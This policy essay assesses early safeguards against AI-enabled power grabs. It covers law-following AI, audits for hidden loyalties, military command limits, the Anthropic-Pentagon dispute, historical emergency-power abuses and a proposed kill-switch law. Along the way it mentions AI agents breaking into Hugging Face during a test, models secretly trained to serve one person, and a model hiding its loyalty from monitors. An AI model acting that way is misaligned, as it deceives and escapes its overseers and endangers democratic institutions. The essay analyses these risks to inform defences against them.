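Narayanan and Kapoor's argument leaves out some of the most important routes to a power grab. The 2025 essay excludes military AI, so it does not cover robot soldiers. Their *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) argues that AI's risks arise when people deploy it, not when they develop it. Yet risks also arise during development. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, and a company head who wanted an AI to be secretly loyal to him would instill that loyalty during training. Resilience also usually depends on the government helping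 the defenders, but in a self-coup the head of government is the attacker. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a reply on the LessWrong forum, adds that gradual early effects do not prove that AI's later effects will resemble those of past technologies.

### Limits on officeholders

Supporters of early safeguards can accept much of this and still want some rules now. The principle that the state needs good reasons to limit freedom protects citizens and companies, but it doesn't entitle a president to an army that obeys him personally. Constitutions have long restricted officeholders without evidence that they would abuse their power. Few people would want a country to wait until a president falsified an election before having someone else count the votes.

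The Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* applies this reasoning to AI by proposing that the executive branch should need Congress's approval before using AI in certain high-risk ways. Congress cannot foresee every design choice well enough to write all the rules in advance, but relying on the executive's good faith would be unwise. The proposal has only one of Narayanan and Kapoor's three warning signs. It is precautionary, but it restricts the people who might commit the abuse and adds a vote in Congress. Its main weakness is that a president's own party might approve whatever he asked for.

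There is also a case for building expertise before anyone knows which rules to write. *Radical Optionality* assumes that AI could transform the world within ten years, that nobody knows what dangers it will bring, and that governments will have to oversee it eventually. An unprepared government would have to improvise in a crisis, when sweeping emergency powers are most tempting. Narayanan and Kapoor also want more technical expertise in government, so the two sides disagree less about preparation than about restrictions on private developers. Supporters of those restrictions can cite Kolt (2024), who argues that leading AI companies are under heavy pressure to outpace their competitors and are unlikely to bear the social cost of the harm they cause.

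### What should count as evidence

The philosopher David Resnik argues that governments should take reasonable measures against threats that are both serious and plausible. A threat is plausible if scientific arguments support it, such as a known mechanism or a close analogy, even if nobody can say how probable it is. Meeting that standard is enough to justify a cheap audit that a legislature can easily cancel, but a rule that closes companies or bans research should require much more.

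Before anyone has used AI to seize power, the best evidence available is a demonstration that a mechanism for doing so can work. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model with a concealed aim and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded. The fourth failed, and it was the only team that could question the model but not examine its internal workings or training data. This result gives legislators a specific reason to guarantee auditors full access, though it does not show that anyone will train a model to be secretly loyal to a person.

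A mechanism can also be legal. In an interview with Yascha Mounk, Dean Ball explains that the US government generally needs a warrant to tap someone's phone but can often acquire personal data by other means. For example, American agencies have bought phone location records from commercial brokers. If AI can examine everyone's records, legislators can see the gap in the law without predicting who will exploit it.

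Partial precedents show that leaders have the motive to seize power and that particular checks can fail. President Yoon's attempt in South Korea is evidence that an elected leader of a rich democracy may order troops into parliament, and that reluctant soldiers can be decisive. It does not show that robots could have replaced those soldiers. If engineers also showed that robots could seal off a parliament building, the Korean case would be a good reason to decide in advance who may command such robots.

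Expert forecasts deserve the least weight when they estimate the chance of a power grab, but they can help with timing. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of measurable milestones, because forecasters can build a track record on them. They note that Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 predictions about AI technology proved very accurate, while his predictions about its social effects were mostly inaccurate. With a good forecast of when robots will be able to do a soldier's job, a parliament could judge how long it has to write rules for them, even if nobody can predict which leader would misuse them.

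## What would safeguards put in place early consist of, and which exist?

Most proposed safeguards try to preserve the ability that soldiers, officials and engineers have today to refuse to help with a power grab. Some would build refusal into AI systems, while others would stop any one person from controlling too many of those systems. Forethought's report on coups recommends versions of nearly all these safeguards. By early December 2026, most existed only as company policies, bills or partial measures adopted for other reasons.

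| Safeguard | Whom it binds | Who could remove it | Does it exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI that refuses to help seize power | A developer's own models | The developer | In some companies' published rules |
| AI that puts the law above its operator | Developers, and agencies that use AI | A legislature, or an agency that buys other systems | Mostly as a proposal |
| Audits for hidden loyalties | Developers | The developer, unless a law requires them | In research, and in voluntary promises of audits in general |
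| Several suppliers for critical systems | Ministries and armed forces | The head of government, unless a law requires them | Partly, for other reasons |
| Limits on how many military systems one person commands | Officers, and perhaps the president | A legislature, or a president who ignores them | No |
| Protected channels for whistleblowers | Companies and agencies | A legislature | Partly |
| Wider access to capable AI | Developers | The developer | Partly, at each company's discretion |

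### Building refusal into AI

The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models lists a few things Claude must never do. One is to help any person or group seize extreme and illegitimate power, even if Anthropic asks. Anthropic wants Claude to refuse, as a human soldier or official might. To judge whether power is legitimate, Claude should consider whether someone is gaining it by a fair process, whether courts, elections or the press can still check it, and whether the person is acting openly.

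The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec address the danger of AI-enabled power grabs mainly by prohibiting particular uses of models, such as persecution, mass surveillance and eroding participation in civic life.

Developers write these rules and can change them. Anthropic's constitution covers its general models, and the company says some specialised models do not fully fit it. A plotter could also divide a plan into tasks that look harmless, or tell the AI that a court has approved the plan.

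Forethought also wants the AI systems that do a company's own research to refuse to help anyone plant a secret loyalty or get around security. In one of its scenarios, engineers ask for ethical limits on a system that will replace senior staff, but managers persuade the company that the limits would reduce productivity. As a result, the system refuses only illegal instructions, and it later helps to plant a secret loyalty because no law forbids it.

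Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a more general limit in *Law-Following AI* (2025), which is that AI agents should refuse to break the law even when their operators order them to. They think this matters most when agents exercise government power. Without this limit, an agent could become what they call an "AI henchman", which would commit crimes for its operator without fear of prison.

Designing AI to follow the law could make some existing laws more effective. For example, law-following robots would have to obey South Korea's 2025 rule against soldiers entering parliament without the speaker's permission. But this design offers less protection against a leader who takes power through a series of lawful steps, or whose judges approve whatever he does. In another of Forethought's scenarios, a president fills the executive branch with AI that puts his directives first, and the courts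 allow it. A rule against illegitimate power covers more of these cases, though it would be harder for an AI to apply than a clear statute.

### Dividing control

An audit for hidden loyalties would examine a model, its training data and its training code. Forethought wants independent groups to do these audits, and wants security strong enough to stop even senior executives from tampering with a model unnoticed. The voluntary audits in the White House accord are not independent enough, because a company head with something to hide could choose a friendlier auditor or end the arrangement.

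Forethought also wants governments to buy military AI from several companies, so that a loyalty planted in one company's systems by its head would affect only part of the armed forces. American policy has moved in this direction for a different reason. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, describe a presidential memorandum of 5 June that gave defence and intelligence agencies 120 days to revise their purchasing rules so that they could quickly bring in the most advanced models "from multiple vendors". Buying from several companies offers little protection if the plotter is the president and every company has agreed to build systems that obey him.

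Limits on command address that problem more directly. Forethought's standard is that no single person should direct enough military AI to stage a coup. Suppose fifty officers each command 2% of a country's military robots. If a tenth of an army can be enough for a coup when the rest stay passive, as Davidson argues, a plotter would need at least five of those officers. But a president who can command or replace all fifty doesn't need any of them to agree in advance. The limit would have to apply to the president too, for example by requiring that a second official, whom the president cannot dismiss, approve any domestic use of the robots. In the United States, lawyers would dispute whether Congress could restrict the commander-in-chief in this way.

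Nothing like this exists in the United States, and Congress is considering a more centralised structure. The Senate's draft defence bill provides for a separate command for autonomous systems (MeriTalk, *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*). This command would handle training and doctrine, while other commands would use the systems in operations (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). Control in the field would therefore stay divided, but anyone who corrupted the new command could affect autonomous systems throughout the armed forces.

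### Whistleblowers and wider access

Whistleblowers need protection from dismissal and someone independent to report to. California's 2025 law on frontier AI protects certain safety employees who report catastrophic risks and requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel. Its definition of catastrophe centres on mass casualties or damage of at least a billion dollars, so a plan to make a model secretly loyal to someone might not qualify.

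For the military, a bill by the Democratic senator Adam Schiff would protect people who report misuse of AI or violations of civil liberties and let them report anonymously, according to MeriTalk's *Democratic Lawmakers Introduce Bills To Curb Pentagon AI Use*. If the reports went to an inspector general, the president might be able to dismiss that official. This safeguard also weakens as AI replaces the staff who could report misuse.

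Sharing capabilities more widely would give other people AI as strong as the plotter's. Developers could let a parliament's auditors, the courts and outside researchers use the same models as their own executives. Forethought also wants developers to disclose what their models can do and how they are using their computing power, because outsiders can't request access to a system they don't know exists. However, a model that helps auditors find a hidden flaw may also help criminals exploit it. Giving access to several vetted groups carries less of that risk than publishing the model, but the company can later withdraw that access.

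### Amodei's limits on democracies

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, argued that democracies should use AI for defence in all ways "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* lists the four tools that concern him: swarms of fully autonomous weapons, mass surveillance, years-long personalised propaganda, and AI strategists, which he compares to a "virtual Bismarck".

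Amodei rules out using AI for mass surveillance or mass propaganda against a democracy's own people. American law already forbids much of this surveillance, but he thinks AI could create situations the law was not written to cover, and he suggests new statutes or even a constitutional amendment. He accepts using the same tools against foreign autocracies. He also thinks democracies may legitimately use autonomous weapons and AI strategists to defend themselves, but fears that a handful of people could operate a drone army without anyone else's cooperation.

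Critics such as the AI researcher Yann LeCun accuse Anthropic of exaggerating dangers to win rules that would hurt competitors with open models. The Decoder instead points out that Anthropic supplies Claude to classified networks partly through Palantir, a data company whose software also helps the US immigration service track down migrants. Amodei's rules do not forbid this, so his company could still end up strengthening the state's power at home.

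### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, tested whether a company could enforce limits like these. Anthropic had a contract worth up to $200 million and was the first leading AI company to put its models on classified government networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The company had relaxed its usual terms for national security work but still prohibited the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

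On 9 January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to require its AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes what followed, based on a court's account. Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him three days to agree. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day, Hegseth and President Trump announced on social media that they would remove the company from the federal supply chain, and Trump told civilian agencies to stop using its products. On 3 March, Hegseth formally declared Claude a "significant supply chain risk", a label the government normally uses for companies tied to foreign adversaries. The department ordered its staff to remove Claude within 180 days and barred contractors from using it in defence work. It signed a contract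 with OpenAI instead, according to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026).

Hegseth had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August. The statute in her case covers sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", and she found that openly enforcing the terms of a contract was neither. She also found that the government had violated the company's freedom of speech by trying to make a public example of it. She blocked the wider punishment, but *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) stresses that she left the department free to choose another supplier.

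On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, reached the opposite conclusion about the other statute, which covers the risk that "any person" might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. The judges held, two to one, that Anthropic had manipulated Claude by training it to decline certain tasks, and that the company's motive did not matter. The majority thought the department could reasonably fear that a "critical defense system" would "fail to engage" when needed, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. It also held that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions. In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson thought Congress had written the law to stop threats such as foreign sabotage, not to cover an American company that openly builds safety limits into its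 products.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny (2026), *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). Seventeen former national security officials supported the company. They warned that no developer could promise to keep its products safe if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked might lead to the same label (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing (Foretek (2026), *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the petition was still pending, and Morse (2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since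 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

The ruling in Washington is enough to keep Claude out of defence contracts until Anthropic wins, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 20 November the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a risk and that the department was not using Claude for "war activities", according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The military had found it hard to stop using Claude, and used it in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed. Anthropic says the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars. It still raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. A smaller supplier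 might not survive such a loss.

The dispute shows that one company's limits can do little to restrict a government. Anthropic kept its rules, but the Pentagon could take its work to OpenAI or Elon Musk's xAI. A House amendment to bar agencies from retaliating against companies for setting such limits failed along party lines in March, according to Newsmax's *Sen. Slotkin Introduces Bill Limiting Pentagon AI Use* (2026).

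The Pentagon also had a reasonable concern. Michael said soldiers would "sleep better" knowing that no company could insert its opinions into the chain of command. Voters did not choose Amodei, and a developer that can train a model to refuse some orders could also train it to serve someone secretly. But Anthropic published its limits, so the government could reject them before relying on the product. The majority's reading of the law gives little weight to this disclosure. If that reading stands, a company that openly trains its AI to refuse to help with a coup could face the same label as one that secretly trains its AI to be loyal to someone.

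### What Congress has proposed for military AI

A statute could set the same limits for every supplier. In March the Democratic senator Elissa Slotkin introduced a bill to ban AI from spying on Americans, launching nuclear weapons or killing without human authorisation (Sen. Elissa Slotkin's office, 2026). But the defence secretary could waive some of its restrictions for up to a year at a time and renew the waiver, according to a summary on congress.wiki. This would let the person most likely to want an exception grant it himself, though he would have to notify Congress.

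The main vehicle is the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual bill that sets defence policy. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its version for fiscal 2027 in June. Liang describes the main AI provisions:

- Commanders would have to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.
- Operators would need to be able to supervise autonomous weapons, intervene and shut them down.
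- The systems would have to comply with the law of war and Pentagon policy, and keep records of how they selected targets.
- The Pentagon would collect reports of failures and near misses.
- AI could not make the decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

The House committee's version mostly told the Pentagon to update its directive on autonomous weapons, which Trump had already ordered it to rewrite. By mid-October, the full House had passed its bill, but the Senate's was still a committee draft (Cooper and Burke (2026), *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). Negotiators were still working on a joint text in late November (Defense Daily, *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*). Disagreements over total spending and the war with Iran made the outcome uncertain, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

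These provisions mainly address unreliable weapons and harm to civilians. They would also help against a power grab by keeping people involved who might refuse, and by preserving records for investigators. But a commander who supported the plot could meet the human-judgement requirement by approving each order. People in the process also don't always have time to think. Just Security cites reports that American forces selected more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran campaign, or more than one every 90 seconds. The Senate text is also less specific about domestic surveillance than the other Democratic proposals.

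Some weaker rules are already law. Under the 2026 act, the Pentagon must tell Congress within 30 days when it waives its directive on autonomous weapons. It must also develop a standard way to assess its AI models by June 2027 and assess the major ones by January 2028. Basumallik and colleagues point out that "major" excludes any system with fewer than 500 users a year. The most powerful models might have only a few users, so the rule could miss the exclusive access that worries Forethought.

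### Could a leader simply remove the safeguards?

A leader determined to seize power would have good reason to abolish these safeguards first. Forethought admits a "real risk" that a powerful leader could remove many of them, but thinks they would still reduce the danger substantially. Some are outside any one person's control, such as oversight by a legislature or terms of service that a developer enforces technically. Others would be harder to scrap if they cost little and people understood their purpose. Some leaders might also consider seizing power only if they saw a clear opportunity, and safeguards could prevent one from arising.

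The Anthropic dispute weakens the argument about technical enforcement, because the Pentagon could replace Claude even though it could not make Claude do what it wanted. Limits built into a product would hold only if every capable supplier kept them, which probably requires a law. Laws also vary in strength. The rule requiring notice before inspectors general are dismissed did not stop Trump from dismissing them, but the 2022 law on counting electoral votes has survived his return to office.

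Forethought's point about opportunity is plausible but hard to test, because coups that leaders never considered leave no record. It fits Davidson's account of coups, since a safeguard that made success look less certain could discourage supporters even if a plotter might eventually get around it.

Removing a safeguard also takes time and attracts attention. Hegseth's dispute with Anthropic became public within days, and the department gave itself 180 days to remove one supplier's software. Judges, legislators and soldiers could use such a delay to resist a leader who was dismantling protections to seize power. The delay would help them much less if he already commanded a robot army that obeyed only him.

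## Can powers created to protect democracy be used against it?

A leader who wants to stay in power might keep a safeguard he can use himself. Several democracies have given governments or courts special powers against people who might overthrow democracy, and officeholders have then used those powers against their opponents. Other countries have had similar powers for decades and done little harm with them. Many AI proposals would also add to the state's authority, so it matters why the outcomes differed.

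### The case for militant democracy

Militant democracy is the doctrine that a democracy may restrict those who would use its freedoms to abolish it. Karl Loewenstein, a German lawyer who had fled the Nazis, made the classic argument for it in *Militant Democracy and Fundamental Rights* (1937). He saw fascism as a technique for winning power more than a set of ideas. Fascist parties used free speech and elections to enter parliament, and abolished both once they controlled the state. Loewenstein wanted democracies to ban private armies and dissolve subversive parties, even at some cost to basic rights.

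Powers created to protect democracy can be used against it because someone in office has to decide who democracy's enemies are. In March 1934, Estonia's head of government, Konstantin Päts, declared an emergency weeks before an election that a far-right veterans' movement seemed likely to win. His actions may have prevented a fascist takeover, but they also ended Estonian democracy. He arrested the movement's leaders, called off the election, later banned all parties and stayed in power until the Soviet occupation of 1940.

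### Weimar Germany

Article 48 of Germany's 1919 constitution let the president take "necessary measures" when public order was seriously disturbed or endangered. He could use the army and suspend seven basic rights. A minister had to countersign, and parliament, the Reichstag, could revoke any measure. The constitution left the details to a later law, which the Reichstag never passed.

The Weimar Republic's first president, Friedrich Ebert, used the emergency powers in Article 48 of the constitution more than 100 times, often against armed uprisings. His successor, Paul von Hindenburg, used them to govern without a parliamentary majority. The Reichstag could revoke emergency decrees, but this was a weak check because the president could dissolve it. When it revoked a budget decree in July 1930, Hindenburg dissolved the Reichstag and issued a revised decree. In the election that followed,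 the Nazis went from 12 seats to 107. In 1932 the Reichstag passed five laws, while Hindenburg issued about 60 emergency decrees.

The Law for the Protection of the Republic was a more deliberate attempt at militant democracy. The Reichstag passed it in July 1922, four weeks after right-wing assassins killed the foreign minister, Walther Rathenau. It allowed bans on hostile organisations and created a special court for plots against the republic. It had a five-year limit, which the Reichstag extended once. Its weakness was that officials and judges who disliked the republic had to enforce it. Prussia banned the Nazi party that November, but Bavaria, where the party was strongest, did not. Bavaria also kept Hitler's trial for the 1923 putsch out of the special court. In *Vier Jahre politischer Mord* (1922), the statistician Emil Gumbel had already measured the bias of the ordinary courts.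 He counted 354 political murders by the right and 22 by the left. Courts executed ten of the left-wing killers and imprisoned others for 15 years on average, whereas the average sentence for a right-wing murder was four months.

On 27 February 1933, four weeks after Hitler became chancellor, an arsonist set fire to the Reichstag. The next day President Hindenburg signed a decree under Article 48 "for defence against Communist acts of violence". It suspended all seven rights that the article allowed a president to suspend, and it left out protections for detainees that some earlier decrees had contained. The suspension was to last "until further notice", and the decree stayed in force until 1945. Police arrested thousands of Communists before the election on 5 March. Ernst Fraenkel, who practised law in Berlin until 1938, recorded in *The Dual State* (1941) how judges stretched the decree's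 reference to Communists to cover even Catholic youth groups.

### India's Emergency

On 12 June 1975 an Indian high court found that Prime Minister Indira Gandhi had broken campaign rules and annulled her election to parliament. On 25 June she had the president declare an emergency on the grounds of "internal disturbance". Her cabinet learned of it the next morning. The government censored newspapers and, by a later official count, arrested about 110,000 people under security laws. Parliament, with many opposition members in jail, barred courts from reviewing the emergency and postponed the next election. In April 1976 the Supreme Court ruled 4–1 that detainees could not challenge their imprisonment even if it was unlawful.

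Gandhi called an election in early 1977, apparently expecting to win, and lost. In 1978 the new parliament passed the 44th Amendment, which repaired the emergency power clause by clause:

- "Armed rebellion" replaced "internal disturbance" as a ground for an emergency.
- The whole cabinet has to advise the president in writing.
- Both houses have to approve within a month, by two-thirds of those voting, and again every six months.
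- A simple majority of the lower house can end the emergency.
- The government can never suspend the right to life and personal liberty.

No Indian government has declared a national emergency since, though police still hold people for long periods without trial under other laws. The amendment is a good example of reactive adaptation, since its drafters knew exactly which words Gandhi had relied on. They could write it only because she had held an election that she could lose.

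### Party bans in Turkey and Thailand

Turkey's Constitutional Court has dissolved more than 20 parties since the 1960s. In 1998 it banned Welfare, an Islamist party and the largest in parliament, for undermining secularism. The European Court of Human Rights upheld that ban, partly because some of the party's leaders had left open the use of force. In 2008 six of the eleven Turkish judges voted to ban the governing AK Party, one short of the seven needed. The party had won 47% of the vote a year earlier. Its leader, Erdoğan, later gained control of much of the state, and in 2021 a prosecutor asked the same court to ban the main pro-Kurdish party.

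In Thailand, judges have repeatedly dissolved parties that won elections. A tribunal appointed by the military government banned Thai Rak Thai in 2007, and the Constitutional Court dissolved the party's successor the next year. In August 2024 the court dissolved Move Forward, which had won the most seats in the 2023 election. The party had campaigned to soften the law against insulting the king, and the judges treated this as an attempt to overthrow the constitutional monarchy. They barred its executives from politics for ten years.

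In most of these cases, judges, prosecutors and soldiers who distrusted the elected government used such powers against it. A rule that restrains only presidents and prime ministers would not have applied to them.

### Hungary's Sovereignty Protection Office

Viktor Orbán's government created the Sovereignty Protection Office in late 2023, saying it would guard against foreign interference in politics. According to ABC Color's *Hungría cierra entidad creada por Orbán para investigar a opositores y críticos* (2026), the office could investigate parties, charities, churches, news outlets and individuals, and publish what it found, but could not punish anyone. It still did damage through its studies, which accused journalists, academics and opposition figures of serving "foreign interests" and which outlets friendly to Orbán then promoted, according to Reuters' *Hungary’s government moves to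 abolish Orban-era Sovereignty Protection Office*.

The definition of a threat was very loose. Rzeczpospolita's *Koniec „putinizacji” Węgier?* reports that questioning the constitution's model of the family could count as one. In 2025 the government tried to give the office the powers it lacked through a bill that could have led to the closure of organisations receiving foreign money. It withdrew the bill after mass protests.

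Orbán lost the April 2026 election to Péter Magyar's Tisza party. Xinhua's *Hungarian parliament votes to abolish Sovereignty Protection Office* (2026) reports that parliament voted 135–44 on 30 June to abolish the office without passing its functions to another body. Because the constitution provided for the office, parliament had to amend the constitution two weeks earlier. Tisza could do that because it held more than two-thirds of the seats, but a new government with a bare majority would have been unable to abolish the office.

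### Romania's annulled election

On 24 November 2024, Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate who had shown little support in polls, led the first round of Romania's presidential election with 23% of the vote. Intelligence files released on 4 December described a coordinated TikTok campaign for him and compared it to Russian operations. Georgescu had declared no campaign spending. On 6 December the Constitutional Court, which had confirmed the first-round result earlier that week, annulled the election after Romanians abroad had begun voting in the second round.

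Defenders of the decision think hidden money and manipulation had made the vote unfair, and that a Georgescu presidency might have been hard to reverse. Critics included Elena Lasconi, the pro-European candidate who would have faced him in the second round. The judges acted on their own initiative, relying on intelligence summaries that nobody could test in court. The Venice Commission, which advises European governments on constitutional law, said in January 2025 that courts should not annul elections solely on classified intelligence. Romanian journalists reported that a governing party had paid for part of the online campaign that ended up helping Georgescu.

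Officials barred him from the new election held in May 2025, which Nicușor Dan, the independent mayor of Bucharest, won. The governing coalition's candidate came third, so the annulment did not keep the incumbents in power. But it established that judges can cancel a national vote over social media manipulation, and a future court with worse motives could cite the case. AI will make manipulation campaigns cheaper to run, and it will also make it easier to claim that one has taken place.

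### What the abused powers had in common

| Power | What set it off | Who decided | Who could review it | End date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reichstag Fire Decree | Communist violence | Hitler's government, with the president's signature | In practice, nobody | None |
| India's Emergency | "Internal disturbance" | The prime minister | A depleted parliament, but not the courts | None |
| Turkish party bans | Threats to secularism or national unity | A prosecutor and the Constitutional Court | The European Court, years later | None for the party |
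| Thai party bans | Threats to the constitutional monarchy | Courts that the military had helped to shape | Nobody | None for the party |
| Hungary's office | Threats to "sovereignty" | An Orbán loyalist | Mainly the EU, slowly | None |

These cases were all chosen because the power did harm, so the pattern needs checking against countries where it did not. West Germany's 1949 constitution lets the Federal Constitutional Court ban parties that seek to undermine "the free democratic basic order". That phrase is vague too, and a ban has no end date. Yet the court has banned only two parties, a successor to the Nazis in 1952 and the Communists in 1956. The government can apply for a ban but cannot impose one, and two-thirds of the judges hearing the case must agree. Parliament's two houses choose those judges by two-thirds majorities, so one party can rarely pick them alone.

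Germany's Constitutional Court has also turned down requests to ban a party. In 2003 it stopped a case against the far-right NPD because the party's leadership contained so many government informers that nobody could tell whose views the evidence reflected. In 2017 it declined to ban the NPD because the party, though it wanted to abolish democracy, was too weak to have a realistic chance of succeeding. The ban on the Communist Party had wider effects. Prosecutors opened more than 100,000 investigations into suspected Communists in the 1950s and 1960s, though courts convicted only several thousand people.

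Finland is an older example. In 1930 the far-right Lapua Movement pressed parliament into passing emergency powers against Communists. Two years later, after an attempted rebellion, the government used those powers to ban Lapua itself, and free elections continued.

The stronger predictor of abuse in this small group is whether the people who use the power also choose the people who judge its use. A vague definition or a missing end date is a weaker predictor and does not guarantee abuse. Turkey and Thailand also had constitutional courts, but neither required rival parties to agree on the judges.

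### Powers the US government already has over AI

The American government has already taken leading AI models offline without a law written for that purpose. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to stop foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two most advanced models. The order covered the company's foreign employees, and Anthropic responded by disabling both models for all customers. Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, reports that Amazon had found a way around one model's safeguards. Anthropic replied that other public models had similar flaws.

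Before lifting the controls on 30 June, the government let selected American organisations use the stronger model. It also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to approved partners. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* quotes Sam Altman's complaint about "the government picking the customers". Officials had a plausible security reason, and nothing shows that they chose customers for their politics. But a less scrupulous government could use the same procedure to give its friends the best AI and deny it to its opponents.

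The appeals court ruling that upheld the Pentagon's "supply chain risk" label for Claude could widen another existing power. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) warns that a tool meant for hostile or compromised suppliers may now be used against domestic companies whose restrictions hinder the government.

President Trump has described these powers in personal terms. In a September 2026 post reproduced in WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026), he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and that the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over AI companies. He also told "Traitors, and Leakers" to beware. AP's *What President Trump says is enough to contain rogue AI* (2026) also reports his claim that his administration had already stopped Anthropic from doing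 "bad, or potentially bad" things.

### Licensing, monitoring and a national project

Under a licensing system, companies would need official permission to build or sell advanced AI. Democrats disagree about licensing, and one idea is a federal charter like those banks hold (National Law Review, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders wants to go much further. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) describes a permanent ban policed by a new Cabinet-level department. Regulators could use either system to stop a reckless developer, but they could also threaten to withhold permission from a company that refused to help with domestic surveillance. The president can fire a Cabinet secretary at will, and after *Trump v. Slaughter* Congress would struggle to put licensing under a commission whose members the president could not fire.

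Compulsory monitoring looks milder than a shutdown switch. The Stop Rogue AI Act, a bipartisan bill, would have a federal standards agency write guidelines for tracking AI agents, verifying who built and runs them, and monitoring them in real time. Giella (2026), in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, notes that Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates prefers mandatory monitoring to a shutdown switch because AI systems cannot yet seize computers and resist being turned off. Tracking would help investigators after an attack like the one on Hugging Face. But if the executive received the records, a president could also see which agents a newspaper or an opposition campaign depended on. House Democrats have instead asked five AI companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours, according to National Law Review. Reporting to Congress keeps any one person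 from controlling the information, but it does not give Congress a way to stop an attack.

A single national AI project would concentrate power the most. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended an AI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. One project might be easier to secure against foreign spies and would remove the domestic race to release models first. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) argues against centralisation, mainly because it would make a power grab easier. The Manhattan Project did not lead to a coup, but a president might use advanced AI to run ministries and arrest the opposition, neither of which was possible with an atomic bomb.

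### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face break-in. The bill covers AI systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop, if the operator offers them to others and earned at least $500 million from them the year before. Operators would have to be able to shut these systems down, and the homeland security secretary could order them to do so after deciding that a "covered incident" had occurred. According to Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the company would carry out the order itself, and the government would get no direct access to its servers. Defying an order could cost a company $20 million a day.

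The text of U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) has several of the weaknesses found in the older emergency powers.

Unintended conduct by the AI counts as an incident if it kills ten people or causes $100 million in damage. Any case outside testing in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend also counts. The first definition is clear, but the second could cover an ordinary malfunction. The secretary would also update each year which companies and systems the law covers, using any factor the secretary thinks relevant.

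*Who decides.* The secretary has to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, but all three work for the president.

A company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider an order, which stays in force meanwhile. If the secretary does not answer within five days, the request is denied. The company can go to the D.C. Circuit, but the bill sets no deadline for a ruling. Congress receives a report but does not vote on the order.

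*Duration.* Neither the power nor an individual order expires.

Unlike Hitler's decree, the bill requires any action to be proportionate to the incident. However, the permitted actions include cutting off an account that the secretary identifies as likely to break the law or the company's terms of service. After a real incident, a secretary could try to include a political opponent's account in the order. A court might well find that disproportionate, but perhaps not until after the election.

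Supporters of the AI Kill Switch Act quoted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu argue that no law guarantees that companies can turn off their most powerful models, and that Congress should act before a crisis. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, replies in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that the shutdown power is "far more likely to be used in the wrong ways". He offers no count of past shutdown powers to support this prediction.

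The bill would do little against an AI-enabled power grab. If a company head trained a model to serve him secretly, the model would be pursuing the goal its developer intended. The bill might still allow an order if the model hid its loyalty from a monitoring system, but somebody would have to discover the concealment first. The bill would not cover systems that a company used only internally. It might not even have covered the Hugging Face break-in, which began in a test of an unreleased model.

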